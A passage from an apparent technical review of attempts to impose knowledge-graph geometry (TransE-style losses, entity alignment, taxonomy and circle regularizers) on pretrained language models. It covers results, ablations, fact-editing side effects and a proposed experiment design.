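| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI, two test sets) | 87.5 / 87.2 | 87.1 / 86.8 | 87.2 / 86.5 |
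| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 91.9 | 90.9 | 91.7 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 92.7 | 92.5 | 92.4 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| Completing Wikidata facts (T-REx) | 24.7 | 23.2 | 24.6 |
| Completing common-sense statements (ConceptNet) | 19.5 | 19.0 | 18.7 |

The first two tests are about entities, and KEPLER improved on both. The next four are the largest tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of general language tests. KEPLER scored 0.2 to 0.7 points below the original RoBERTa on all four. The results are mixed when compared with the control, so the graph loss did little harm to general language performance as long as training also included masked-word prediction. Without the masked-word loss, the score on TACRED fell to 62.0%.

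The T-REx result is more surprising. T-REx tests whether a model can complete sentences such as "Paris is the capital of", using facts from Wikidata, the source of KEPLER's training graph. After training on 20 million Wikidata triples, KEPLER completed these sentences no better than the original RoBERTa. It only recovered what the control lost by training on the extra text. On another set of facts, made from the SQuAD reading test, KEPLER did improve, from 9.1% to 14.3%. Where the loss applies helps explain the T-REx result. Training a model to summarize descriptions so that $s + r \approx o$ doesn't directly train it to produce the word "France".

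The gain on TACRED seems to come partly from better use of context. KEPLER beat the control by 0.8 points when Wang and colleagues hid the two entities' names, and by 2.1 points when they showed only the names, which tests stored knowledge. At classifying relations in medical text from one example each, KEPLER scored 66.4%, compared with 64.7% for RoBERTa and 54.4% for ERNIE, which inserts ready-made TransE vectors into the encoder's middle layers.

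Wang and colleagues used different training settings for the two kinds of test: 10 passes and $\gamma = 4$ for language, and 30 passes and $\gamma = 9$ for link prediction. The language scores therefore don't show how well the best link predictor kept its general abilities.

### Reading the whole triple at once

RoBERTa reads the descriptions of Paris and France separately in the main version of KEPLER. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Language Semantic and Structure Embedding for Knowledge Graph Completion*, put the subject, relation and object into a single input. Their method, LASS, averages the last-layer states over the tokens of each part to get $s$, $r$ and $o$, and scores the triple as

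$$b - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s + r - o\rVert^2$$

with $b$ fixed at 7. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on a loss based on this score, with 15 corrupted triples for each true one.

The single input removes TransE's main restriction but also weakens the geometry. Attention connects the three parts, so the vector for France can differ depending on whether the subject is Paris or Lyon. The two cities therefore no longer have to share a vector. But France then has no fixed position, so one can't follow relations from point to point as in a TransE embedding. The encoder could compute whether the triple is true from its text and then adjust the three averages to match the result, much as the classifiers that Xue and colleagues trained needed only one number from a hidden state.

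On the FB13 graph of facts about people, the best version of LASS classified 91.8% of triples correctly, compared with 81.5% for TransE. Most of that gain probably comes from reading text, because KG-BERT, an earlier method that has BERT classify the triple's text without a translation formula, reached 90.4%. On WN11, a graph of word meanings, KG-BERT scored 93.5% and the version of LASS built on the smaller BERT model scored 93.3%.

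Results on link prediction were similar. The best version of LASS ranked the right entity in its top ten for 78.6% of queries on WN18RR, far above TransE's 50.1%. On FB15k-237 it reached 53.3%, compared with 46.5% for TransE and 65.0% for the strongest method in the comparison, which uses the graph's structure. Shen and colleagues tested LASS on graph completion, not on general language ability. Its loss has no masked-word term, and KEPLER scored lower on TACRED when trained without one, which suggests a real risk that training with LASS damages general language ability.

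*KG-BiLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a decoder, the type of model that generates text. It removes the restriction that tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, and uses links in the graph to help determine which tokens can attend to one another. A subject's hidden state can therefore depend on the question that follows it, which is impossible in an ordinary decoder.

Training uses two losses. The first makes the model predict masked words and entities from the final state one position earlier. The second pools the final states for a text or a small subgraph into one vector, then pulls together the vectors for two randomly altered versions of the same input and pushes away those for other inputs. This second loss contains no relation vectors, so it doesn't require any relation to be a translation or an affine map.

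KG-BiLM's average 1/rank on Wikidata5M was 0.403, higher than TransE's and KEPLER's. For unseen entities it was 0.748, compared with 0.402 for KEPLER's best version and 0.714 for SimKGC, an earlier text-based method. But the loss on the pooled vectors contributed little, since removing it lowered the Wikidata5M score only to 0.397. Removing the masked predictions instead lowered it to 0.390, and restoring ordinary attention lowered it to 0.383. Chen and colleagues say the model can still generate text, but the main experiments measure only link prediction.

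### Tying words in a sentence to nodes in a graph

*BALI* (Sakhovskiy and Tutubalina, 2025) applies its loss closer to the states that earlier studies of relations examined. It uses PubMedBERT and BioLinkBERT, encoders trained on biomedical text. When a sentence mentions a disease, BALI averages the last-layer states over the tokens of the disease's name. A graph neural network computes a second vector for the same disease from up to three of its neighbours in UMLS, a large medical knowledge graph. The loss pulls the two vectors together and has the same form as the one Bisliouk and colleagues used to match passages to facts.

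Bisliouk and colleagues trained only a map between two fixed spaces, but Sakhovskiy and Tutubalina trained the text encoder and the graph network together. They also included the masked-word loss, and they discarded the graph network after training. Training used 1.67 million sentences and took about nine hours on four GPUs for the smaller models.

The most useful results come from the ablations. The table shows PubMedBERT's accuracy on two sets of medical questions, averaged over ten runs.

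| Training | PubMedQA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond PubMedBERT's own | 63.1% | 67.8% |
| Masked words only, on the same sentences | 63.8% | 70.6% |
| Match to the concept's name, without neighbours | 58.9% | 71.4% |
| Match to a neighbour's name through TransE | 64.2% | 70.5% |
| Match to the neighbours written out as text | 65.0% | 72.2% |
| Match to the graph network | 65.2% | 74.0% |
| Match to the graph network, without the masked-word loss | 60.5% | 64.5% |

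The full method gained 6.2 points on BioASQ, but 2.8 came from the extra sentences. The TransE version did no better than the extra sentences alone on BioASQ and only 0.4 points better on PubMedQA. The neighbours seem to help, since matching to the name alone did worse than the full method on both tests. But PubMedBERT's scores had standard deviations of about three to four points across runs, so the smaller differences could be noise. In the larger BioLinkBERT model, the full method lowered the PubMedQA score from 69.5% to 68.7% and barely changed the others.

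The largest gains were in matching a mention to the standard name of a concept. On one set of diseases, PubMedBERT's accuracy without task-specific training rose from 49.5% to 68.1%. This task is close to what the loss trains directly, because the graph network starts from the encoder's own vectors for concept names. SapBERT, which was already specialized for the task, fell from 39.6% to 28.0% on social-media posts. All the tests are biomedical, so they don't measure the effect on general language ability. Sakhovskiy and Tutubalina leave decoders to future work.

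### Replacing the facts with random ones

Removing the graph tests whether the whole procedure helps, but testing whether the facts matter requires keeping the procedure and scrambling the facts. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* for five systems that add knowledge to BERT-style encoders. Some, such as ERNIE, insert entity vectors, while K-BERT inserts triples as text. Normally, a sentence about the company WorldCom comes with knowledge about WorldCom. In the random version, it comes with knowledge about an arbitrary entity, during both fine-tuning and testing. A third version replaces the knowledge with random noise. The table shows F1 scores, and those for the three versions with added input are averages over five runs.

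| System and test | Plain BERT | Matched | Random | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, finding medical terms | 92.5 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| LUKE, reading comprehension | 90.9 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.3 |
| ERNIE, entity types (OpenEntity) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| ERNIE, relations (TACRED) | 66.0 | 63.8 | 63.7 | – |
| ERNIE, relations (FewRel) | 84.9 | 87.9 | 85.6 | – |

In all but one of these comparisons, whether the knowledge was correct made almost no difference. Fu and colleagues also gave an already trained ERNIE the wrong entities at test time, and more than 99.6% of its predictions on TACRED stayed the same. The projector studies needed both of these controls, which ERNIE's inserted vectors failed on TACRED.

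The exception is FewRel, where matched knowledge was 2.2 points better. Fu and colleagues suspect that the inserted vectors reveal the answer. The task in FewRel is to identify the relation between two entities, and its labels match relations in Wikidata. ERNIE's vectors come from TransE, in which $o - s \approx r$, so subtracting one inserted vector from the other approximates the relation that the system is supposed to infer from the sentence. If so, ERNIE can use TransE's geometry, but only when that geometry directly provides the label.

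Fu and colleagues suggest that random knowledge improves on plain BERT because it works like noise added during training, which can reduce overfitting. In ERNIE, matched, random and noisy inputs all narrowed the gap between training loss and validation loss. But some of ERNIE's and LUKE's advantage over plain BERT could come from other differences. Both were trained on real entity knowledge before fine-tuning, and LUKE builds on RoBERTa, which is stronger than BERT.

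Added knowledge worked better when Fu and colleagues replaced detailed facts with broad categories, such as that Grumpy Cat is a cat and a cat is an animal. With these categories, matched knowledge scored 87.3 on FewRel and random knowledge scored 83.4. BERT without any added knowledge scored 84.9, so part of that gap came from the random categories lowering the score.

These experiments do not refute KEPLER, because they scramble knowledge during fine-tuning, whereas KEPLER uses the graph in pretraining and needs no added input afterwards. Fu and colleagues cite KEPLER as a partial success. But KEPLER's control removes the graph loss instead of scrambling the facts. A stricter control would train the same model on triples with shuffled objects. If its TACRED score still rose to 72%, the gain would come from practice in summarizing descriptions, not from the facts.

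Fu and colleagues also ran a small test on a decoder, asking ChatGPT 50 questions about relations in text with and without knowledge added to the prompt. ChatGPT got 44 right with no added knowledge, 44 with Wikidata triples, and 46 with broad categories. A difference of two questions is too small to mean much, and the test had no random version for comparison.

### How much of the graph did the models absorb?

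*What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?* (Hou, Fu and Sachan, 2022) compares entity vectors before and after knowledge training to estimate which triples changed them. It examines ERNIE and K-Adapter. K-Adapter freezes RoBERTa and trains a few added layers to classify relations.

Let $x_i$ be the original model's vector for entity $i$. Their probe tries to reproduce the information in the trained model's vector for that entity by mixing $x_i$ with the vectors of its neighbours in the graph:

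$$\sum_{j} a_{ij}\,W x_j, \qquad \sum_j a_{ij} = 1$$

The sums run over the entity itself and its neighbours. Small networks transform the vectors before and after this step. If the trained model's vector for Adam Smith contains new information about Kirkcaldy, his birthplace, the probe should give Kirkcaldy a large weight. A triple counted as absorbed if its weight exceeded 0.1.

By this measure, both models absorbed only about 20–30% of the triples. K-Adapter did especially badly on dates, absorbing under 0.01% of birth dates but 11% of birthplaces. The number of training sentences about a triple did not correlate with its weight. By contrast, Merullo and colleagues found a strong link between frequency and linear maps in ordinary pretraining, though the two studies measure different things.

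The threshold affects these percentages. The weights for one entity add up to 1, so at most nine of its neighbours can exceed 0.1. If China has 100 neighbours, at least 91 of them can't exceed the threshold in China's weights, however much the model learned. Hou and colleagues acknowledge choosing the threshold heuristically. The probe also ignores relation labels, so it can't distinguish learning that Paris is France's capital from learning only that the two are connected.

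To check the probe, they retrained both models using only the knowledge it counted as absorbed. This left K-Adapter with 10% of its training sentences, and its score on OpenEntity stayed at 75.9. That result alone is weak support for the probe, because Fu and colleagues' results suggest that such scores may depend little on which facts a model receives. The reverse experiment is more convincing, because removing the supposedly absorbed knowledge and keeping the rest gave much worse results on FIGER, another test of entity types.

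Some evidence suggests that these models learned part of the graph, but how much is uncertain. Neither model uses KEPLER's loss. Applying the probe to KEPLER would show whether a model learns more of the graph when its whole encoder is trained on it.

### Relation slots beside a frozen model

*Position* (2026) describes adapting an existing model, for example by attaching small modules to a frozen one, as the practical alternative to expensive pretraining. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) attaches a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Engels and colleagues used to find the circles of weekdays and months. Researchers don't usually decide in advance what each direction in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary will represent, but AlignSAE reserves some directions for the relations in an ontology (here, a fixed list of relation types).

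They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on biographies of 1,000 invented people and questions about them, then froze it. There were six relations: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. The autoencoder has 100,000 free slots and one slot per relation. For a hidden state $h$ at the end of a question, slot $k$ has the value

$$z_k = \max(0,\; w_k\cdot h + b_k)$$

The autoencoder multiplies each slot's value by that slot's output direction and sums the results to reconstruct $h$. It trains for 50 passes on reconstruction alone, then for another 100 with several added losses. The most important one pushes the university slot's value to be the highest of the six relation slots when the question is about a university. Another discourages the free slots from carrying the same information. A third requires a small network to predict the actual answer from the six relation slots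 alone. This last loss partly conflicts with the aim of giving each slot one clean meaning, because the slots' values then have to carry information about the person as well as the relation.

At layer 6 of 12, each relation had its own slot, and the score for one-to-one matching was perfect. At the lowest layer, the signal for each relation was spread over several slots. Yang and colleagues trained on two question templates and tested on two others, so that memorizing the training templates wouldn't be enough to succeed.

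The concept-swap test checks whether the slots' directions affect the answer. For example, when GPT-2 is given a question about which university someone attended, the researchers add the output direction for "birth city" to the hidden state. The swap succeeds if GPT-2 outputs that person's birth city. At layer 6, 85% of swaps succeeded. This is good evidence that GPT-2 uses these directions to select which fact to retrieve, at least for the six relations and invented people in the test.

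But the autoencoder does not put an ontology into GPT-2. Apart from the cutoff at zero, each slot is a linear probe that detects which relation a question is about. The slots don't encode links between entities, so they can't show that a person studied in the city where they now work. No loss makes a relation a translation or an affine map from subjects to objects. GPT-2's weights also stay fixed while the autoencoder trains. If Yang and colleagues replaced the six labels with a different ontology and retrained the slots, GPT-2's hidden states for the same questions would not change unless someone used the new slots to edit them.

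## Why is external structure hard to impose on a pretrained model?

No published study seems to have directly tested whether TransE's geometry can be imposed on a pretrained decoder. Such a test would penalize the decoder's hidden states for ordinary sentences whenever they depart from that geometry, then measure how its answers change. KEPLER and LASS applied TransE-style losses to encoders, and AlignSAE did not change the decoder's weights. The evidence that external structure is hard to impose on decoders therefore comes from a few related experiments and, indirectly, from work on mathematics, fact editing and ordinary fine-tuning.

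### The closest direct tests

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Graph-Infused Fine-Tuning for Structured Reasoning in Large Language Models*, come closest in form. A graph neural network computes vectors from the triples in T-REx, and training adds the squared distance between these and the language model's own vectors to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_i \lVert h_i^{\text{text}} - h_i^{\text{graph}} \rVert^2$$

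The system answered 86.4% of questions correctly, compared with 83.7% for the best earlier method in the comparison. But it also mixes the graph vectors directly into the language model's vectors, so it could use the graph even if the penalty did nothing. Zhang and colleagues don't report results without the penalty or name the language model they started from, so the result is very weak evidence that the penalty helps.

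A better test uses a biological taxonomy. He, Tan and Peng (2026), in *Learning Taxonomic Trees with Hierarchical Representation Regularization for Large Multimodal Models*, fine-tuned decoders that accept images to name an animal or plant at every level, from the broadest group down to the species. For each level, they average the hidden states at the image's token positions, giving more weight to positions that match the level's name. They map the results into hyperbolic space, a curved space with exponentially more room further from the centre, which suits a branching tree. Each parent $p$ has a cone, and a child $c$ should lie inside it:

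$$\max\big(0,\; \angle(p,c) - \omega(p)\big)$$

Here $\angle(p,c)$ is the child's angle from the cone's axis and $\omega(p)$ is the cone's half-width. A second loss pushes apart categories with the same parent. The table shows results for animals in Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

| Layers with the penalty | All six levels correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning at all | 15.9% | 39.0% |
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 14.1% | 40.4% |
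| 7 | 14.6% | 40.5% |
| 14 | 14.4% | 39.0% |
| 21 | 11.3% | 37.6% |
| 28 | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| All | 12.1% | 38.8% |

So an outside taxonomy can help, at least at layer 28. On a set of bird photographs, the gain was much larger, from 9.4% to 35.4%. He et al. describe layer 28 as the model's last. If it is, the penalized image states there can't affect the answer directly, because no later layer uses them and the answer comes from other positions. The gain would have to come from the penalty's effect on the weights of earlier layers. The main experiments also have no scrambled taxonomy for comparison.

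The clearest success used no outside structure. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" without any loss on its answers. As Feucht and colleagues had found, Llama answers these questions by adding ordinary numbers. It represents the numbers on several circles, and on the circle with period 10, for example, 3 and 13 share a point. In practice the points are noisy. Todd and colleagues trained LoRA matrices to bring them closer to their ideal positions at layer 18:

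$$L_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_v \frac{\lVert \hat\mu_v - \mu_v \rVert^2}{r_0^2}$$

Here $\hat\mu_v$ is the average position over all prompts containing the number $v$, $\mu_v$ is its target on the circle, and $r_0^2$ measures how spread out the averages were before training. A second term controls how far individual states scatter around their average.

Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% that Todd and colleagues got by training on the correct answers. They had rotated, centred and scaled each target circle to fit the one Llama already had, so training only refined existing geometry. A knowledge graph provides no such starting point unless the model already represents the graph's relations in the same way.

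### Geometry that doesn't suit the model

Several obstacles could explain why that difference matters. The evidence for them varies.

| Obstacle | Status |
|---|---|
| The graph's geometry doesn't suit the model | Derived for exact translation, conjectured for most other geometries |
| One graph vector has to match many hidden states | Derived for the last layer, conjectured for earlier ones |
| Later layers misread vectors that have moved | Derived if those layers stay fixed, conjectured if they can adapt |
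| Training can satisfy the loss without changing the answers | Derived, and demonstrated for other geometric losses |
| A change to one fact spreads to others | Demonstrated for editing and fine-tuning |
| Later training erases the new structure | Demonstrated for an invented taxonomy |

Exact translation would give Paris and Lyon the same vector because both are in France, and in GPT-J an added vector predicted answers much less well than an affine map. A more flexible geometry may not match the model either. A calendar graph would probably suggest placing the twelve months on one ring, but Todd and colleagues got their best results from number circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, not 12. If relation maps mostly extract broad properties, such as an associated country, the model may also have no separate vector for each relation that a loss could adjust.

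A model can also memorize a graph without its hidden states taking on the graph's geometry. In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* (2026), small transformers trained on 60-node graphs recalled the links of chains and cycles almost perfectly, but the distances between their node vectors had almost no correlation with distances in the graph. The distances matched much better for graphs in which every node has three links, and for rings with some links rewired at random. Noroozizadeh and colleagues, however, found that nodes on the same path had similar vectors, so the outcome seems to depend on details of the graph and the training. Recalling a chain doesn't require the vectors to lie along a line, and a loss that forces them onto one may not improve recall.

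Imposing the same target structure could also require a small correction in one model and a large one in another. In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how tree-like the distances between hidden states are in ten open models. The results differed strongly between model families of similar size, around 7 or 8 billion parameters, but depended only weakly on size.

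### One entity, thousands of hidden states

Before contextual models became standard, fitting word vectors to a graph was a well-defined problem because each entity had one vector and there were no later layers to disturb. *Retrofitting Distributional Embeddings to Knowledge Graphs with Functional Relations* (2017) describes doing this with a separate penalty for each relation, which can take TransE's form.

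In Llama-3.1-8B, a thousand mentions of Paris produce 32,000 hidden states at the name's last token, one for each mention and layer. A penalty could pull them all towards one graph vector, but in the last layer this conflicts with predicting text, because identical states there give identical next-token probabilities. Those probabilities should differ after "She spent the summer in Paris" and "The delegates signed the Treaty of Paris". In a middle layer, the penalty might harm prediction less, because later layers can still retrieve the context from other positions through attention.

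Todd and colleagues avoid much of this problem by constraining averages, so a single state can be far from the target as long as the average is right. The same approach might work for entities, although an average over all mentions of "Paris" would mix the French capital with Paris, Texas.

Many entity names also span several tokens, and a decoder learns to predict tokens, not entities. *K-ON* (2025) addresses this mismatch at the output by adding several small networks to the last hidden state, each predicting one token of an entity's name, and applying a single loss to the whole name. This allows training on whole entities, but it doesn't require their hidden states to have any particular arrangement.

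### Later layers read particular directions

Suppose the unembedding vector for France is (1, 0) and the one for Spain is (−1, 0). A final hidden state of (2, 0) gives France a probability of 98%. Suppose training then rotates every hidden state by 90 degrees. The distances between states stay the same, but this state is now (0, 2), and France and Spain each get 50%. Rotating the unembedding vectors the same way would restore the original probabilities.

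Middle layers have the same problem on a larger scale. In a 32-layer model, the attention and feed-forward matrices of the 16 later layers take the state from layer 16 as input, directly or indirectly. Fine-tuning can adapt these matrices, but nobody has shown how much training they need to adapt to a graph-based geometry.

The taxonomy results only partly fit this explanation. The penalty lowered accuracy at layer 21 and raised it at layer 28, as one would expect if moved vectors disturb the layers above them. But it made little difference at layers 7 and 14, which have even more layers above them. Perhaps those higher layers had enough capacity to adapt, or perhaps early image states contain little that the penalty could disturb.

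### Meeting the loss without changing the answer

A loss can also fall to zero while the model's answers stay almost the same. Suppose a model wrongly places Lyon in Spain, and its hidden state has two coordinates, $a$ and $u$. Only $a$ affects the answer. France scores $2a$ and Spain scores $-2a$, and before training $a = -1$ and $u = 0$. A graph loss reads the state through a fixed map that adds the two coordinates, and its target for cities in France is 1:

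$$L_{\text{graph}} = (a + u - 1)^2$$

| State | $a$ | $u$ | Graph loss | Probability of France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −1 | 0 | 4 | 1.8% |
| Only $u$ changes | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1.8% |
| Only $a$ changes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 98.2% |
| Both change equally | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The loss is the same for the last three rows. Its gradient is also the same for $a$ and $u$, so gradient descent on the state would end at the last row. If the map added up 99 unused coordinates as well as $a$, each would move by only 0.02, and France would end up at 1.9%. The language-modelling loss can make this worse. If $a$ also affects predictions that are already good, that loss penalizes any change to $a$, so training fits the graph by changing the unused coordinates instead.

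Something similar happens with other geometric losses in real models, although their coordinates don't divide so neatly into used and unused. In *Representation Without Reward*, Sengupta (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to turn English descriptions into regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, and tested 22 auxiliary losses. Some straightened the path of the hidden states from token to token, others spread the states more evenly, and others trained the model to predict one part of its representation from another. Many clearly changed the geometry. The strongest result was a gain of 2.5 percentage points in exact matches, with a p-value of 0.003. However, a few lucky results are to be expected when testing 22 losses. The standard Bonferroni correction would lower the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0023, and no gain survived the corrections Sengupta used.

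One of the losses acted on the model's output probabilities, so changes that had no effect on the output couldn't reduce it. Its gradient pointed partly in the same direction as the language-modelling loss's, but accuracy didn't improve reliably. When Sengupta trained all the weights instead of LoRA matrices, the gains were 0.04 and 0.52 points on the two benchmarks, well within the noise. Changes in directions the decoder doesn't use therefore can't fully explain the null result. None of these losses used a knowledge graph, and the task may not have needed better geometry of this kind.

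Even in the successful experiment on months, the improved circles had little direct effect. When Todd and colleagues copied only the trained model's positions on those circles into the original model, accuracy rose from 36.3% to just 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models' states differed most reproduced most of the trained model's improvement. The loss evidently changed other parts of the hidden state too, and those changes mattered more than the changes to the circles it targeted.

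Their second task was to break lines of text at a fixed width, for which Llama represents the number of characters along a helix. Training on the helix reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 4.6. Yet the hidden states fit an ideal helix much better after training on the helix ($R^2 = 0.93$) than after ordinary fine-tuning (0.73). How closely the states match the target is therefore a poor guide to the model's performance.

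The same gap appears without any geometric training. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) found that language models can represent the levels of a taxonomy in orthogonal directions, as theory predicts for a hierarchy, and still give answers that contradict the taxonomy. In some cases, random facts helped knowledge-enhanced encoders about as much as true ones, so the gain evidently didn't depend on the graph's content.

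### What happens to the other facts

So far the worry has been that a graph loss might change too little. It could also change too much. Suppose a model scores answer $a$ for an entity as $w_a \cdot e$, where $e$ is the entity's vector. One gradient step on a new fact about Lyon, with learning rate $\eta$ and current probability $p$, adds $\eta(1-p)\,e_{\text{Lyon}}$ to $w_a$. The score of the same answer for Marseille then rises by

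$$\eta(1-p)\; e_{\text{Lyon}} \cdot e_{\text{Marseille}}$$

If the vectors for Lyon and Marseille have length one and a cosine of 0.9, an update meant for Lyon also produces 90% of the same increase for Marseille. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) derives a similar effect for attention, under simplifying assumptions. A graph loss that gives related entities similar vectors would strengthen this effect.

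In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) measured how far such changes can spread. They built a knowledge graph by arranging the same 2,048 entities around three rings, in a different random order on each. Every ring has eight relations, which lead one to four steps clockwise or anticlockwise. They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through this graph, written as alternating entities and relations. The model recalled 94–99% of the facts, depending on the ring, and answered 79–94% of questions that combined two relations in ways it hadn't seen. Its hidden states were also arranged in rings.

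They then changed single facts with ROME, a method that directly rewrites the weights of a feed-forward layer. To measure the damage, they compared the distances between all pairs of entity vectors before the edit ($D_0$) and after it ($D_*$):

$$R = \frac{\lVert D_* - D_0 \rVert_F}{\lVert D_0 \rVert_F}$$

The subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the pairwise distances between three entities are 3, 4 and 5, and an edit changes the 5 to a 6, then $R = 1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$.

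Some edits replaced a true fact with a false one. The table shows the average effect on rings that the editing method was supposed to preserve, by how far the new object was from the old one.

| Steps from old to new object | $R$ | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | −2 points |
| 2 | 20.8 | −67 points |
| 3 | 25.3 | −75 points |
| 4 | 27.3 | −75 points |

Edits that corrected the model's own mistakes also lowered recall, by about 22 points, so the damage isn't limited to false facts that contradict the rest of the graph. The result for corrections is more relevant to graph training, where the new facts are supposed to be true.

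Nishi and colleagues call the distortion "representation shattering" and suggest that it causes the loss of accuracy. Distortion and accuracy loss were closely related across edits, with an $R^2$ of about 0.9, but a large change to the weights could cause both, and they don't claim a formal proof. $R$ also changes with size as well as shape. Tripling every distance gives $R = 2$ while leaving a ring perfectly round, although their plots do show the rings breaking up.

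The effect also appeared in a pretrained model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, when the researchers used a related method called MEMIT to insert 36 false facts about the order of the months. The further the false answers were from the right ones, the more the ring of months distorted and the worse the model did on MMLU-Redux, a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

An auxiliary loss should do less damage than these edits because it changes the weights gradually and the language-modelling loss can repair some of the damage. Newer editing methods also try to limit the harm. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) finds that the feed-forward vectors of Llama 3 8B and GPT-J lie mostly in a low-dimensional subspace, which its method protects during edits. Applying the same protection to a graph loss could keep the graph out of directions the model relies on, but might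 also push it into directions the model doesn't use.

### When spreading helps

Some spreading is desirable. A model that learns that someone lives in Paris should also conclude that they live in France. Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, found that a linear map often connects two such predictions. They gave Llama 3 models about 10,000 different words as $X$ in "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of", and recorded the scores for about a hundred cities and countries. They then fitted

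$$F_{\text{country}}(X) \approx W\,F_{\text{city}}(X) + b$$

on half of the words and tested it on the other half. Unlike the relation maps of Hernandez and colleagues, this one goes from one set of output scores to another.

Peng and colleagues fitted the map before post-training, the extensive further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and it still worked afterwards. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on one fact at a time and checked whether it also learned the related fact.

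| Learned fact → related fact | Correlation of scores | Related fact followed | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| City → country | 0.89 | 53.7% | 0.8% |
| Fruit → colour | 0.48 | 11.6% | 6.7% |
| CEO → company | 0.55 | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| X+1 → X+2 | 0.93 | 0.0% | 9.1% |

The last row shows why a high correlation isn't enough. The map for sums mostly copies the number, so teaching the model that "X+1=" gives 5 also makes it answer 5 for "X+2=". The city map has similar errors. Its weight from Indianapolis to India is 0.15, compared with −0.05 to the United States, likely because "Indianapolis" and "India" are spelled similarly. Teaching the model that someone lives in Indianapolis led it to place them in India.

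When someone tries to impose a graph on a model, new facts therefore spread along connections the model already has, including the wrong ones. Peng and colleagues tested where these connections come from by keeping Llama's vocabulary vectors but replacing its deep layers with one small, untrained network. They then trained this network on 1,024 pairs of city and country statements. When the pairs were correct, facts about new people carried over from city to country 97.7% of the time. When they shuffled the countries, so that Shanghai went with Japan, Tokyo with France and Paris with China, the rate fell to 22.7%. A network this small is weak evidence of what a full model could learn with enough training, but the result suggests that structure is much easier to add when it agrees with the vectors pretraining has already produced.

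### Forgetting the new structure

Even if training succeeds, the structure may not last. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) trained models on made-up words from an invented taxonomy. The training text showed which things shared properties but never stated the categories. The models learned the taxonomy anyway, and extended a new property more readily to members of the same category than to members of other categories. This ability faded after the evidence for the taxonomy was removed from the training data. The study describes this as extending earlier findings that models forget individual facts inserted during pretraining.

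Old knowledge is at risk too. In the KEPLER experiments, extra text alone made RoBERTa slightly worse at completing Wikidata facts.

The invented taxonomy was forgotten but the city-to-country map was resilient, plausibly because ordinary text keeps mentioning cities together with their countries, while nothing outside the experiment supports the taxonomy. If so, a graph that repeats what text already implies would be easy to retain but add little, and one that adds something new would need continued training to be retained.

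### Small models, poor graphs or poor losses?

These obstacles may be less serious than they look, because most attempts so far had obvious weaknesses. Resource limits restricted KEPLER to one corrupted triple for each true one. Sengupta's null result comes from a 1-billion-parameter model, and many of the losses in that study weren't specific to the task. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a loss favoring straighter paths made models slightly more confident without harming their predictions. It tentatively attributed the small effect to limited models and data.

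Geometric training doesn't have to damage a model, either. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) used a penalty to make a 2-billion-parameter model's features more nearly orthogonal, and the model's score on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K stayed about the same. *GeoLAN* (2026) improved geometric measures in Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, often without lowering accuracy, and its benefits were largest in mid-sized models. Scale also helped only some of the relations that Peng and colleagues studied. In larger models, the weights became more accurate for the map from cities to countries but not for the one from CEOs to companies.

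It might also be easier to build the structure in from the start than to add it later. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, a forum post, argues for organizing the representations of important concepts during pretraining, before later layers depend on a different arrangement. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't address how to change a model that already exists.

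One experiment could separate most of these explanations. It would use several sizes of one decoder family and a graph of invented entities, so that no model could know the facts already. All models would read the same sentences, which would state some of the facts and leave the others to the graph. The runs would differ in three ways:

- The loss uses either the true triples or the same triples with their objects shuffled.
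- Each relation is either a translation or an affine map, initially fitted to the model's own states.
- The loss applies either to directions that change the model's answers when edited, or to an equally large random subspace.

The main measure would be accuracy on questions about facts that appear only in the graph, with tests of general ability before and after further training on ordinary text.

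| If the main problem is | we would expect |
|---|---|
| Small models | the advantage of true over shuffled triples to grow with size |
| Translation as the form of the loss | affine maps to beat translations at every size |
| Unused directions | a benefit only when the loss applies to directions that affect answers |
| Forgetting | a benefit that disappears after further training |
| Outside structure itself | no advantage for true triples in any version |

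The three choices give eight versions, plus a control without any graph loss. Testing these on three model sizes with five random seeds each takes 135 training runs, which is practical with LoRA on models of up to about 8 billion parameters. The repeated seeds are needed because several reported gains are only a few points, about as large as the differences between runs of the same method. To test the effect of poor graphs, researchers could repeat the best version with different amounts of missing or incorrect graph data.
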